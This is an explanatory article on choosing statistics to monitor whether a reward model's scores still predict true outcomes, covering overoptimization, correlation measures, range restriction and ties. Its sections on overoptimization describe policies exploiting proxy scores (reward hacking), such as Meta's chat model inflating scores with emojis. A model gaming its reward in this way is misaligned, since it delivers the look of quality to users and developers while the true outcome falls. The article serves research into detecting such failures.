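# Which statistic to track to tell whether a reward model still predicts true outcomes

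## What a reward model predicts and what it means for that to stay stable

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with one small extra layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The score is a prediction of the *true outcome*, which is the measure of how good the response is. That measure depends on the task. It might be a careful human judgement of a summary or whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers use the score as a stand-in because training a language model takes far more judgements than any team of people could supply.

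Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys other uses of reward models, including choosing among candidate solutions, filtering training data and supplying rewards where no automatic check exists. All of these uses require repeated checks that high scores still go with good responses.

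### Training from pairs

The usual training data are comparisons, not grades. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ converts the gap between two responses' scores into a predicted probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point gap gives 73%, and a two-point gap gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines the loss to minimize for each pair as −log σ(score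 of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so training sets no zero point, and a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as a score of 3 on another. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of Meta's social chat models. The Meta team found that low average scores, which are commonly used to find prompts a model handles badly, were unreliable for this purpose because the averages often reflected the length of the responses or the number of turns in the conversation.

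### Two ways of using the score

Researchers call the language model under optimization the *policy*. The simplest way to use a reward model, *best-of-N*, leaves the policy unchanged. A developer samples N responses to one prompt, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. There is no optimization when N is 1, and optimization pressure grows as N increases.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Without some restraint the policy may drift towards text unlike anything the annotators compared, so developers usually subtract a penalty. The objective, in the form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give it, is

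average score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient λ sets how strongly the new policy is penalized for moving away from the old one. For Ackermann and colleagues, the main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, which implies that the reward model is inaccurate in some regions.

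### The rise and the fall

Practitioners had noticed for some time that optimizing too hard for a score could make outputs worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Tracing the effect properly would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and could check the results against the gold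 model as often as they liked.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off, and then fell. This is *overoptimization*: the score keeps rising under optimization while the true outcome stalls or falls. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

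best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial return on optimization and β is the rate at which the proxy's faults reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gain is back to zero. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. The team chose the curve using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance. It acted like stopping the run early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

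Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score would then select partly for noise, so each extra point of proxy score would bring, on average, only Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold, or half a point if the two variances are equal. That gain is always positive, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score falls rather than merely flattens. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving outside the distribution on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will reward length, and optimization will then produce answers longer than any in the training data, at lengths where longer answers are no longer better.

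The curve has held up reasonably well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 preference comparisons. They conclude that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks harm. Because of the logarithm, ten times as much data raises that limit by only about 2.3 units of KL. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collects evidence of overoptimization in other training methods.

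Still, an imperfect proxy does not have to produce a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It ranks every response correctly, so no amount of best-of-N will do systematic damage with it. The damage depends on whether the proxy's errors fall on the responses that optimization favors. Results measured against a gold model also may not carry over to people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In addition, two reward models may resemble each other more closely than either resembles a human judge.

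Meta's experience suggests that the effect also occurs outside simulation. The reward model scored the twelfth version of the company's chat model above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long randomized test with real users, depth of engagement, the outcome Meta cared about, fell by 2.9%. The share of responses containing emojis had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues have since treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning, though this threshold is based on only a handful of releases.

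### Predictive stability

*Predictive stability* means that the relation between score and true outcome stays the same over time and as the policy changes. For a fixed kind of prompt, the relation has been stable if responses that score 2 this month are as good on average as those that scored 2 last month, and the same is true for every other score. A reward model can be stable and mediocre, like the noisy proxy above, whose scores always need the same discount. The scores themselves can also change, since a policy that is really improving ought to score higher.

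Training on pairs does not ensure that a reward model stays accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann and colleagues explain that annotators compare responses from the starting policy, so training finds the parameters that work best for those responses. Once the policy has moved, other parameters would generally work better, and if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited data from the old policy will not fix this. In their small two-dimensional example, the reward model was accurate around the starting policy but quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on pairs from a standard test set can be a misleading guide to accuracy on the outputs of the policy being trained. Stability is therefore a property of a reward model and a policy together, so it makes little sense to certify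 the reward model alone.

The relationship between predicted and true outcomes can stay stable, at least for a time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model against a reward that estimates the probability of a correct answer, and checked all 25,600 samples against an answer key. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. That is a short run, though, and a steady average can hide errors that cancel out.

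### Why a tracked number moves

We infer the relation between score and outcome from a statistic computed on a sample of scored and labelled responses, and that statistic can change for three different reasons. A company faces the same problem when it gives job applicants a test and checks every quarter whether the test scores agree with managers' later ratings of the people it hired.

If the company rewrites the test or the managers start rating more strictly, agreement may drop even though the applicants haven't changed. The equivalent here is a change in the reward model or the labels. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied language models that serve as judges and that a supplier can update without notice. Replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and instructing the same model to grade more strictly lowered some averages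 by more than 0.2. Li detects such changes by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. The policy can't affect that set, so if the result shifts, the judge has changed. Human labels can change too. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect consistency. The average rose by 0.44 points out of 10, too little to distinguish from chance with so few raters.

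Now suppose the test and the managers stay the same, but applicants begin to take coaching courses, so the test is given to a different kind of applicant. Similarly, a policy's outputs change from month to month during training. A reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on data up to September 2024 ordered 72.5% of the pairs in that month's batch as the annotators did, but only 56% to 58% in the next three batches. Meta had kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant, so a change in labeling probably doesn't explain the drop. But new user conversations probably contributed to it along with new responses, and the reward model had trained on data from the first batch, which gave it an advantage there.

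A reward model's agreement with annotators can fall even when the relation between its scores and the true outcomes stays the same. Meta collected human comparisons in fourteen weekly batches while building a chat model, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs annotators judged nearly equal grew dramatically as the policy improved. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator picks the better of two responses 88% of the time when the true gap is two points, but only 62% of the time when it is half a point. Even a perfect reward model would therefore agree with annotators less often as the gaps narrowed.

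A reward model's measured agreement with true outcomes can also shift by chance when the sample is small. Small samples are normal because labels cost money. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that a team rechecks every week on about 300 human-labelled items. If the true agreement rate stayed at 70%, random samples of 300 would show between 65% and 75% in 19 weeks out of 20. Checking more often produces more false alarms unless the test accounts for it. When Li reran an ordinary significance test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams with nothing to find.

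These causes call for different responses. A changed judge needs recalibrating, a changed policy may mean retraining the reward model or halting the run, and a small sample needs more labels. A team that retrains both models every few weeks will usually face all of these causes at once.

Checking whether a reward model still predicts true outcomes requires first choosing a statistic to track. The five options are Pearson correlation, rank correlation, pairwise agreement, calibration error, and accuracy among the top-scoring outputs. The last arguably matters most, because optimization draws its outputs from the top of the score range. But one statistic can improve while another gets worse on the same data, so whoever is monitoring the model has to decide which changes are a reason to act.

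## Pearson correlation and the set of outputs it is computed on

A common first check on a reward model is the Pearson correlation, written r, between its scores and the true outcomes. It measures how closely the two follow a straight line. To compute it, take a sample of responses and express each score as a distance from the average score, in standard deviations (SD). Do the same for the true outcomes, then multiply the two distances for each response and average the products:

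r = average of [(s − mean of s) / SD of s] × [(t − mean of t) / SD of t]

In Pearson's r, s is a response's score and t is its true outcome. A response adds to r when its score and outcome are both above average or both below average, and subtracts from r when one is above and the other below. The value of r ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, all the points lie on a rising straight line, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend. The square of r is the share of the variance in outcomes explained by a straight-line fit to the scores, so r = 0.70 leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

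Adding ten to every score or doubling every score does not change r, because the formula subtracts the means and divides by the standard deviations. This suits reward models, since training on pairs sets no zero point, but it also hides some changes that matter. If a judge told to grade more strictly, like the one Li studied, lowered every score by the same amount, r would not change, although fewer responses would pass a fixed threshold.

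Curvature in the relation between score and outcome lowers r. If scores follow a normal distribution and each extra standard deviation of score multiplies the true outcome by e (about 2.7), the reward model orders every pair of responses correctly and the score determines the outcome exactly, yet r is only 0.76. If the outcome peaks at the average score and falls equally on both sides, r is zero. That could happen if the score just increased with length and medium-length answers were best. So a drop in r may mean that the scores have become less informative, or only that the relation has become more curved.

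### One output in a thousand

If one of 1,000 outputs with a correlation of 0.70 is given a score 50 standard deviations above the mean score and a true outcome 2 standard deviations below the mean outcome, the correlation falls to about 0.32, even though the other 999 are unchanged. The product of that output's standardized score and outcome is −100, which lowers the average product from 0.70 to 0.60. Its effect on the spread of the scores is larger. Its squared distance from the mean score is 2,500, against about 1,000 for all the others together, so the standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to 1.87. Dividing 0.60 by 1.87 gives 0.32.

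Outliers can also create a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined automatic measures of translation quality at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Each data point was a translation system with an average human rating. For English to German, a measure called YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 systems, but −0.01 without two outlying systems. It correctly gave one very bad system a low score, but its scores did not track human ratings among the rest. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a bad system a very high score, and removing that system moved the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. BLEU, an older and much better known measure that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 for English to Kazakh when outliers were removed. These correlations rest on a dozen or two points each, so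 a monitor with thousands of labelled responses is less sensitive to outliers, but the example above shows that one response in a thousand can still distort the correlation if it is extreme enough.

A response with an absurdly high score and a poor outcome may be the most useful point in the sample for anyone about to optimize against the reward model, because best-of-N would return that response if it were among the candidates. This is a reason not to delete such points. Mathur and colleagues look for outliers in the human ratings alone for a similar reason. A point that is unusual only when the two scores are considered together may be an error of the measure, and the check is meant to find such errors. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, suggest inspecting the data and clipping extreme scores. A monitor who does this should record how many scores were clipped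 and the true outcomes of those responses.

### A narrower spread of scores

If a company hires only the top scorers on its test, the correlation between test scores and managers' ratings will be weaker among those hired than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that more than half a century ago the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among those who got in.

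The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Measure scores and outcomes in standard deviations of the original sample, and suppose that the average outcome at each score lies on a straight line. The slope of that line is r, and the scatter around it has variance 1 − r². Now let the spread of the scores shrink to a fraction k of what it was, while the line and the scatter stay the same. The scores now account for only r²k² of variance in the outcomes, and the scatter still contributes 1 − r². The new correlation is therefore

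rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

If the correlation starts at r = 0.70 and the standard deviation of the reward model's scores falls by half (k = 0.5), the correlation drops to 0.44. At k = 0.25, it drops to 0.24. The regression line has not moved, so a given score still predicts the same average outcome. The reward model can therefore appear to be failing when the policy's outputs have only become more uniform.

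The calculation also runs backwards. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, due to the psychologist Robert Thorndike. If K is the original standard deviation of the scores divided by the present one, and r is now the correlation in the narrower sample, the correlation over the original range is

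Kr / √(1 + r²(K² − 1)),

which turns 0.44 back into 0.70 when K is 2. The correction assumes a straight line and equal scatter at every score. In psychology, Pfaffel and colleagues report, corrected correlations are less biased than uncorrected ones even when the data violate these assumptions in various ways. That is less reassuring here. Under overoptimization the relation between score and outcome bends at high scores, and a formula that assumes a straight line will happily restore a correlation that no longer exists.

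Looking at the slope and the scatter directly is safer. If only the spread of scores has narrowed, both stay the same. If the reward model has actually become worse at predicting the outcome, the slope falls or the scatter grows. But the slope also falls when responses have become more alike in true quality rather than in score. In the example, halving the spread of outcomes lowers it from 0.70 to 0.28. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) narrowed the range of outcomes in this way. It tested models that predict how people will rate audio quality, split the recordings into two and then four bands by their average human rating, and found that the correlations within a band differed significantly from those over the whole range. Switching from Pearson to rank correlation did not fix the problem.

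Range restriction also adds noise to comparisons over time. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* points out that it produces artificial variation between studies of the same kind of test. A reward model's monthly correlations will fluctuate for the same reason when responses are more varied in some months than in others.

The problem is worst when the sample is both narrow and small. In 2019 the organizers of WMT's comparison of quality measures found that for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation shrank as they dropped the weaker translation systems, and was near zero or negative when only the four best were left. Mathur and colleagues concluded that there were too few data to say whether the measures were less reliable for strong systems. They had moved a window of four systems along the ranking and found that, from German to English,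 BLEU's order matched people's order for the systems ranked second to fifth but was the exact reverse for the top four.

### Between prompts and within them

Responses are grouped by prompt. A *pooled* correlation is computed on all responses at once, regardless of prompt. A *within-prompt* correlation is computed on the differences left after subtracting each prompt's average score from its responses' scores and its average outcome from their outcomes.

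Dilanni and Deutsch prove that the Pearson correlation of a set of points equals the Pearson correlation of the differences between all pairs of those points. With 5,000 prompts and four responses to each, there are about 200 million pairs of responses, but only 30,000 of them, fewer than two in 10,000, are pairs of responses to the same prompt. The pooled correlation therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between responses to different prompts. If some prompts are so easy that every response to them is good, a reward model can achieve a fairly high pooled correlation by giving higher scores to responses to easy prompts.

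Dilanni and Deutsch included a control among 26 quality measures for English-to-German translation that receives only the source sentence. It must give every translation of a sentence the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them, and its correlation within sentences is 0.000. Its pooled correlation was 0.262, which ranked thirteenth, ahead of BLEU at 0.149. Translation research has not settled on one practice. According to *Ties Matter* (2023), WMT traditionally computed the correlation separately for each source sentence and averaged the results. It switched to pooling in 2021, and in 2022 it used both methods and a third that groups by translation system.

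Averaging separate correlations also has a weakness, because each one is computed on only a few points. If all translations of a sentence are perfect except for one with a minor error, that one becomes an extreme outlier within its group. Dilanni and Deutsch therefore compute a single correlation over the within-sentence differences from all sentences. When every prompt has the same number of responses, this equals the correlation computed after subtracting each prompt's average. They also tested what happens when a different random constant is added to each sentence's scores. Of the four statistics they compared, only the pooled correlation of the raw scores changed.

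The within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for optimization. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change which output best-of-N picks. It also doesn't change which policy is best under the reinforcement learning objective, because it shifts every policy's average score by the same amount.

### What a pooled correlation of 0.47 was worth

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much the distinction matters in practice. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from Llama models of 70 and 405 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg used the dataset's quality labels, which range from 0 to 1, as the true outcome, but acknowledged that they are proxies too. The pooled correlation was 0.47 and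 the within-prompt correlation was 0.27.

The aim in best-of-4 is to pick a good response, so Landesberg also computed the *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's picks achieve:

recovery = (outcome of judge's picks − outcome of random picks) / (outcome of best picks − outcome of random picks),

with each outcome averaged over prompts. A judge no better than chance has a recovery of 0%, and one that always finds the best response has 100%. Suppose the four responses to a prompt are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.74 on average. A judge that gives all four the same score recovers nothing, and one that reliably picks the second best has a recovery of −27%, because on this prompt only the first is worth finding. GPT-5's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. It picked the best response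 31.6% of the time, where chance would give about 25%.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. These shares set the weights in the pooled correlation, which are √(0.74 × 0.81) = 0.77 for the between-prompt correlation and √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.22 for the within-prompt correlation. Within-prompt agreement therefore contributed only 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06 of the pooled 0.47. If GPT-5 lost all ability to tell a good response from a bad one to the same prompt, the pooled correlation would fall only to 0.41. In a sample of 300 independent responses, a change of that size could easily be chance. For someone monitoring a reward model used in best-of-N, this is a worse defect than the low recovery, because the pooled correlation would barely change even if the model could no longer rank responses to the same prompt.

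Ties made the problem worse, because the choice between tied responses is random. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 16.1% of pairs in the labels. The bunching of scores on a few levels seems to matter more than the small number of levels, because in Landesberg's simulation a 20-level scale lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%.

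Landesberg tested whether the judge could detect differences that its scores did not express by having GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in this best-of-2 setting rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. About 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate these totals, but direct comparison was also right on 78.5% of the pairs that separate scoring had left tied although the labels favoured one response. Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter best-of-4 test, where the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons, on 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% and 68.6%, on 40 prompts, and the comparisons used about twice as many tokens. The 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% on the main benchmark that the small test is very unlikely to be typical of it, and neither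 result settles which format is better.

In an idealized case the within-prompt correlation predicts recovery exactly. Suppose that scores and outcomes within a prompt are jointly normal and never tie. A response whose score is one standard deviation above the prompt's average then has an outcome that is, on average, r standard deviations above it, where r is the within-prompt correlation. Best-of-N picks the highest score, so the expected gain is r times the gain from picking the highest outcome, for any N. Recovery equals r. For GPT-5 this would give 27%, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and to departures from the normal model. On 500 of the prompts, five other judges came fairly close to the rule:

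| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In the table, the pooled correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as their recovery, whereas the within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. A pooled correlation may therefore be good enough for choosing between judges on a fixed set of outputs, though five judges is very few. But it is misleading about the level of recovery and about comparisons between different sets of outputs. In a pilot with 24 prompts, four samples per prompt from a single model, and GPT-5.2's scores as the labels, GPT-4.1-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70, higher than in the table, but a recovery of 2.2%.

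Changing the set can also make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt on the main benchmark, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. This is the reverse of range restriction, and it affects recovery as well as correlation. It also matters how much of the variation in outcomes lies between prompts. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, where the outcome was correctness, only 30% of the variance in outcomes lay between problems. The pooled and within-prompt correlations were much closer there, at 0.38 and 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

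### When the comparison across prompts is the task

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the top fraction of the whole pool. Here, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can move every response to that prompt into or out of the kept set. The same applies when responses are accepted above a fixed score. Training on pairs of responses to the same prompt does not determine these constants.

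Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that a reward model that is better at ranking responses within a prompt can be worse at selecting responses across prompts. They trained small reward models on human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, for four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned both the differences between responses to a prompt and the prompt's average rating, while another learned only the differences. Each version then kept the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of the two model sizes, 1.7 billion parameters, the differences-only version ordered more pairs within prompts correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it kept had a lower average rating (3.226 against 3.345). Random selection would have given 2.850 and perfect selection 3.808. The gap in average rating, about 0.12 points, appeared in all five repetitions of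 the training. A third version, trained on average ratings shuffled between prompts, did no better than the differences-only version, so the benefit came from having the right average for each prompt.

A second experiment changed the reward models' scores without changing the models. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve responses separate from the candidates and subtracted the mean score of those twelve from each candidate's score. This preserves every ordering within a prompt, so pairwise accuracy, best-of-N choices and the within-prompt correlation all stay the same. But the average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six open reward models they tested, and it also fell for two of Anthropic's Claude models acting as judges.

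However, a higher average rating does not necessarily mean better training data. Raw scores favour prompts whose candidate responses are all good. After the subtraction, between 28 and 91 more of the 454 kept responses came from the third of prompts with the worst-rated candidates. A developer who wants examples of hard questions might prefer that set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained language models on data filtered in each way and found no difference between them. But both models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, so training had barely changed them and the experiment could hardly have shown which data were better.

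## Rank correlation and pairwise agreement

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. A *rank correlation* measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the true outcomes, and leaves out the sizes of the gaps. The two common versions are Spearman's rho (ρ) and Kendall's tau (τ). Both range from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Here are five responses to one prompt:

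| Response | Score | True outcome | Rank by score | Rank by outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2.2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.6 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | −0.7 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. For n responses without ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

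The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of incorrectly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Five responses form ten pairs. The reward model orders eight correctly and gets two wrong because it puts A above both B and C, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

Rho penalizes large displacements more heavily than tau does. If a reward model swapped the best two responses with each other and the worst two with each other, it would also have two wrong pairs and a tau of 0.60, but its rho would be 0.80, because no response would be more than one place from its true rank.

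*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the reward model orders as the true outcome does, here 0.80. Without ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so

pairwise accuracy = (τ + 1) / 2.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) derives this equation and notes that WMT, the translation conference, reported tau in 2020 and adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. The two statistics always rank reward models in the same order on the same pairs, so tracking both adds nothing. Tracking accuracy on a benchmark's fixed pairs alongside tau on fresh responses can be useful, because the pairs are different.

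### What to expect from normal data

If scores and outcomes are jointly normal, the Pearson correlation r determines both rank measures. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the conversions for large samples:

τ = (2/π) arcsin r

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

| Pearson r | Spearman ρ | Kendall τ | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
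| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

A tau of 0.49 and a rho of 0.68 can therefore describe equally good reward models. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) proves that the formula for tau also holds for every elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution and others with more extreme values.

If tau is well above the value that r implies under these conversions, the relation may be curved or a few outliers may be pulling r down. In the earlier example where each standard deviation of score multiplied the outcome by e, r was 0.76, which implies a tau of 0.55, but tau was 1. The one absurd output among 1,000 that cut r from 0.70 to 0.32 belongs to only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so it can lower tau by at most 0.004. If tau is well below the value that r implies, outliers may be creating most of the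 correlation, as the very bad translation systems did for YiSi-2.

Xu and colleagues also derive how extreme outliers affect each statistic. Suppose r is 0.70, but 1% of responses come from a second population whose scores and outcomes are unrelated and extremely spread out. The Pearson correlation then falls almost to zero, while tau goes from 0.49 to 0.48 and rho from 0.68 to 0.66. This robustness helps if the outliers are labelling errors, but it is a drawback if they are responses that exploit a flaw in the reward model.

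Using ranks also loses some precision. By Xu and colleagues' formula, estimating a correlation of 0.70 from tau takes about 15% more labelled responses than estimating it directly, if the data are normal.

### How ties count

*Ties Matter* lists six existing versions of tau, which differ mainly in how they treat ties. Its central example translates easily to reward models. Six responses have true outcomes of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A coarse reward model scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it recognizes the four equal responses but swaps the best two. A fine-grained one scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets the best two right but separates responses that are equally good. Their pairwise accuracy depends on the rule:

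| Rule | Coarse | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|
| Count a tie as correct if the true outcomes also tie | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Leave out pairs with equal true outcomes | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Give half a point for any tie | 0.73 | 0.80 |

*Ties Matter* recommends giving credit for matching ties, which makes sense when a user wants to know whether two translations are equally good. For best-of-N, however, the fine-grained reward model is better because it returns the best response, while the coarse one returns the second best. Giving different scores to equally good responses does no harm in this setting. The half-point rule gives the expected accuracy when ties are broken at random. It also preserves the equation between accuracy and tau, as long as tau is the original version, which divides by the total number of pairs.

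*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher rule, counting a pair as correct only if the preferred response scores strictly higher. Under that rule, the GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's study, which tied two-thirds of its pairs, could get at most about a third of them right. Among the 18 measures of translation quality in *Ties Matter*, one based on GPT-4 ranked first under a common version of tau but fifteenth under a version that treats its ties as errors.

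Ties can also remove prompts from the average, because most versions of tau are undefined when all the responses to a prompt have the same score, and researchers usually drop such prompts. In *Ties Matter*, a measure called MaTESe averaged 0.281 and one called Metric-X averaged 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296. A monitor should therefore record how many prompts went into each month's figure.

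True outcomes can often tie. In the English-to-German data, 53% of pairs had equal human ratings, mostly because neither translation contained an error. When matching ties counted as correct, a measure that gave every translation the same score had an accuracy of 0.534, not far below the best measure's 0.605.

Reward models with continuous scores almost never produce exact ties. *Ties Matter* therefore treats any gap smaller than a threshold as a tie, and picks the threshold that maximizes accuracy. For Chinese-to-English translation, the best threshold for one year's data did not suit the next year's, probably because the share of tied human ratings had risen from 23% to 41%. Anyone using this method over time has to either keep a threshold that no longer fits or choose a new one, which changes the statistic along with the data.

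### Which pairs go into the figure

Pairs with similar true outcomes are harder to order. In the normal model with r = 0.70, a reward model orders 57% of pairs correctly when their true outcomes are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and 92% when they are two standard deviations apart. The same reward model can therefore have very different accuracies on different sets of pairs.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested language models as judges on several standard collections of response pairs. Leaving out ties, GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on 94.0% of pairs in RewardBench but only 81.2% in JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95.6% and 96.4%, so the two judges differed by less than two points on RewardBench and by about 15 on JudgeBench. Ma and colleagues deliberately made hard pairs, in which both responses are good by general standards but only one follows a particular user's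 preferences. No reward model they tested exceeded 76% in any subject area.

Reporting accuracy separately for each size of gap in true reward can reveal failures that a single average would hide. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding DINO* for a reward model that judges a robot's progress from camera images. They excluded pairs whose true rewards differed by less than 1% of the range. Accuracy was above 80% for gaps between 6% and 70% of the range but dropped for larger gaps, which ought to be easy. Two images can look almost the same even though the robot has just lost its grip on the object in one of them.

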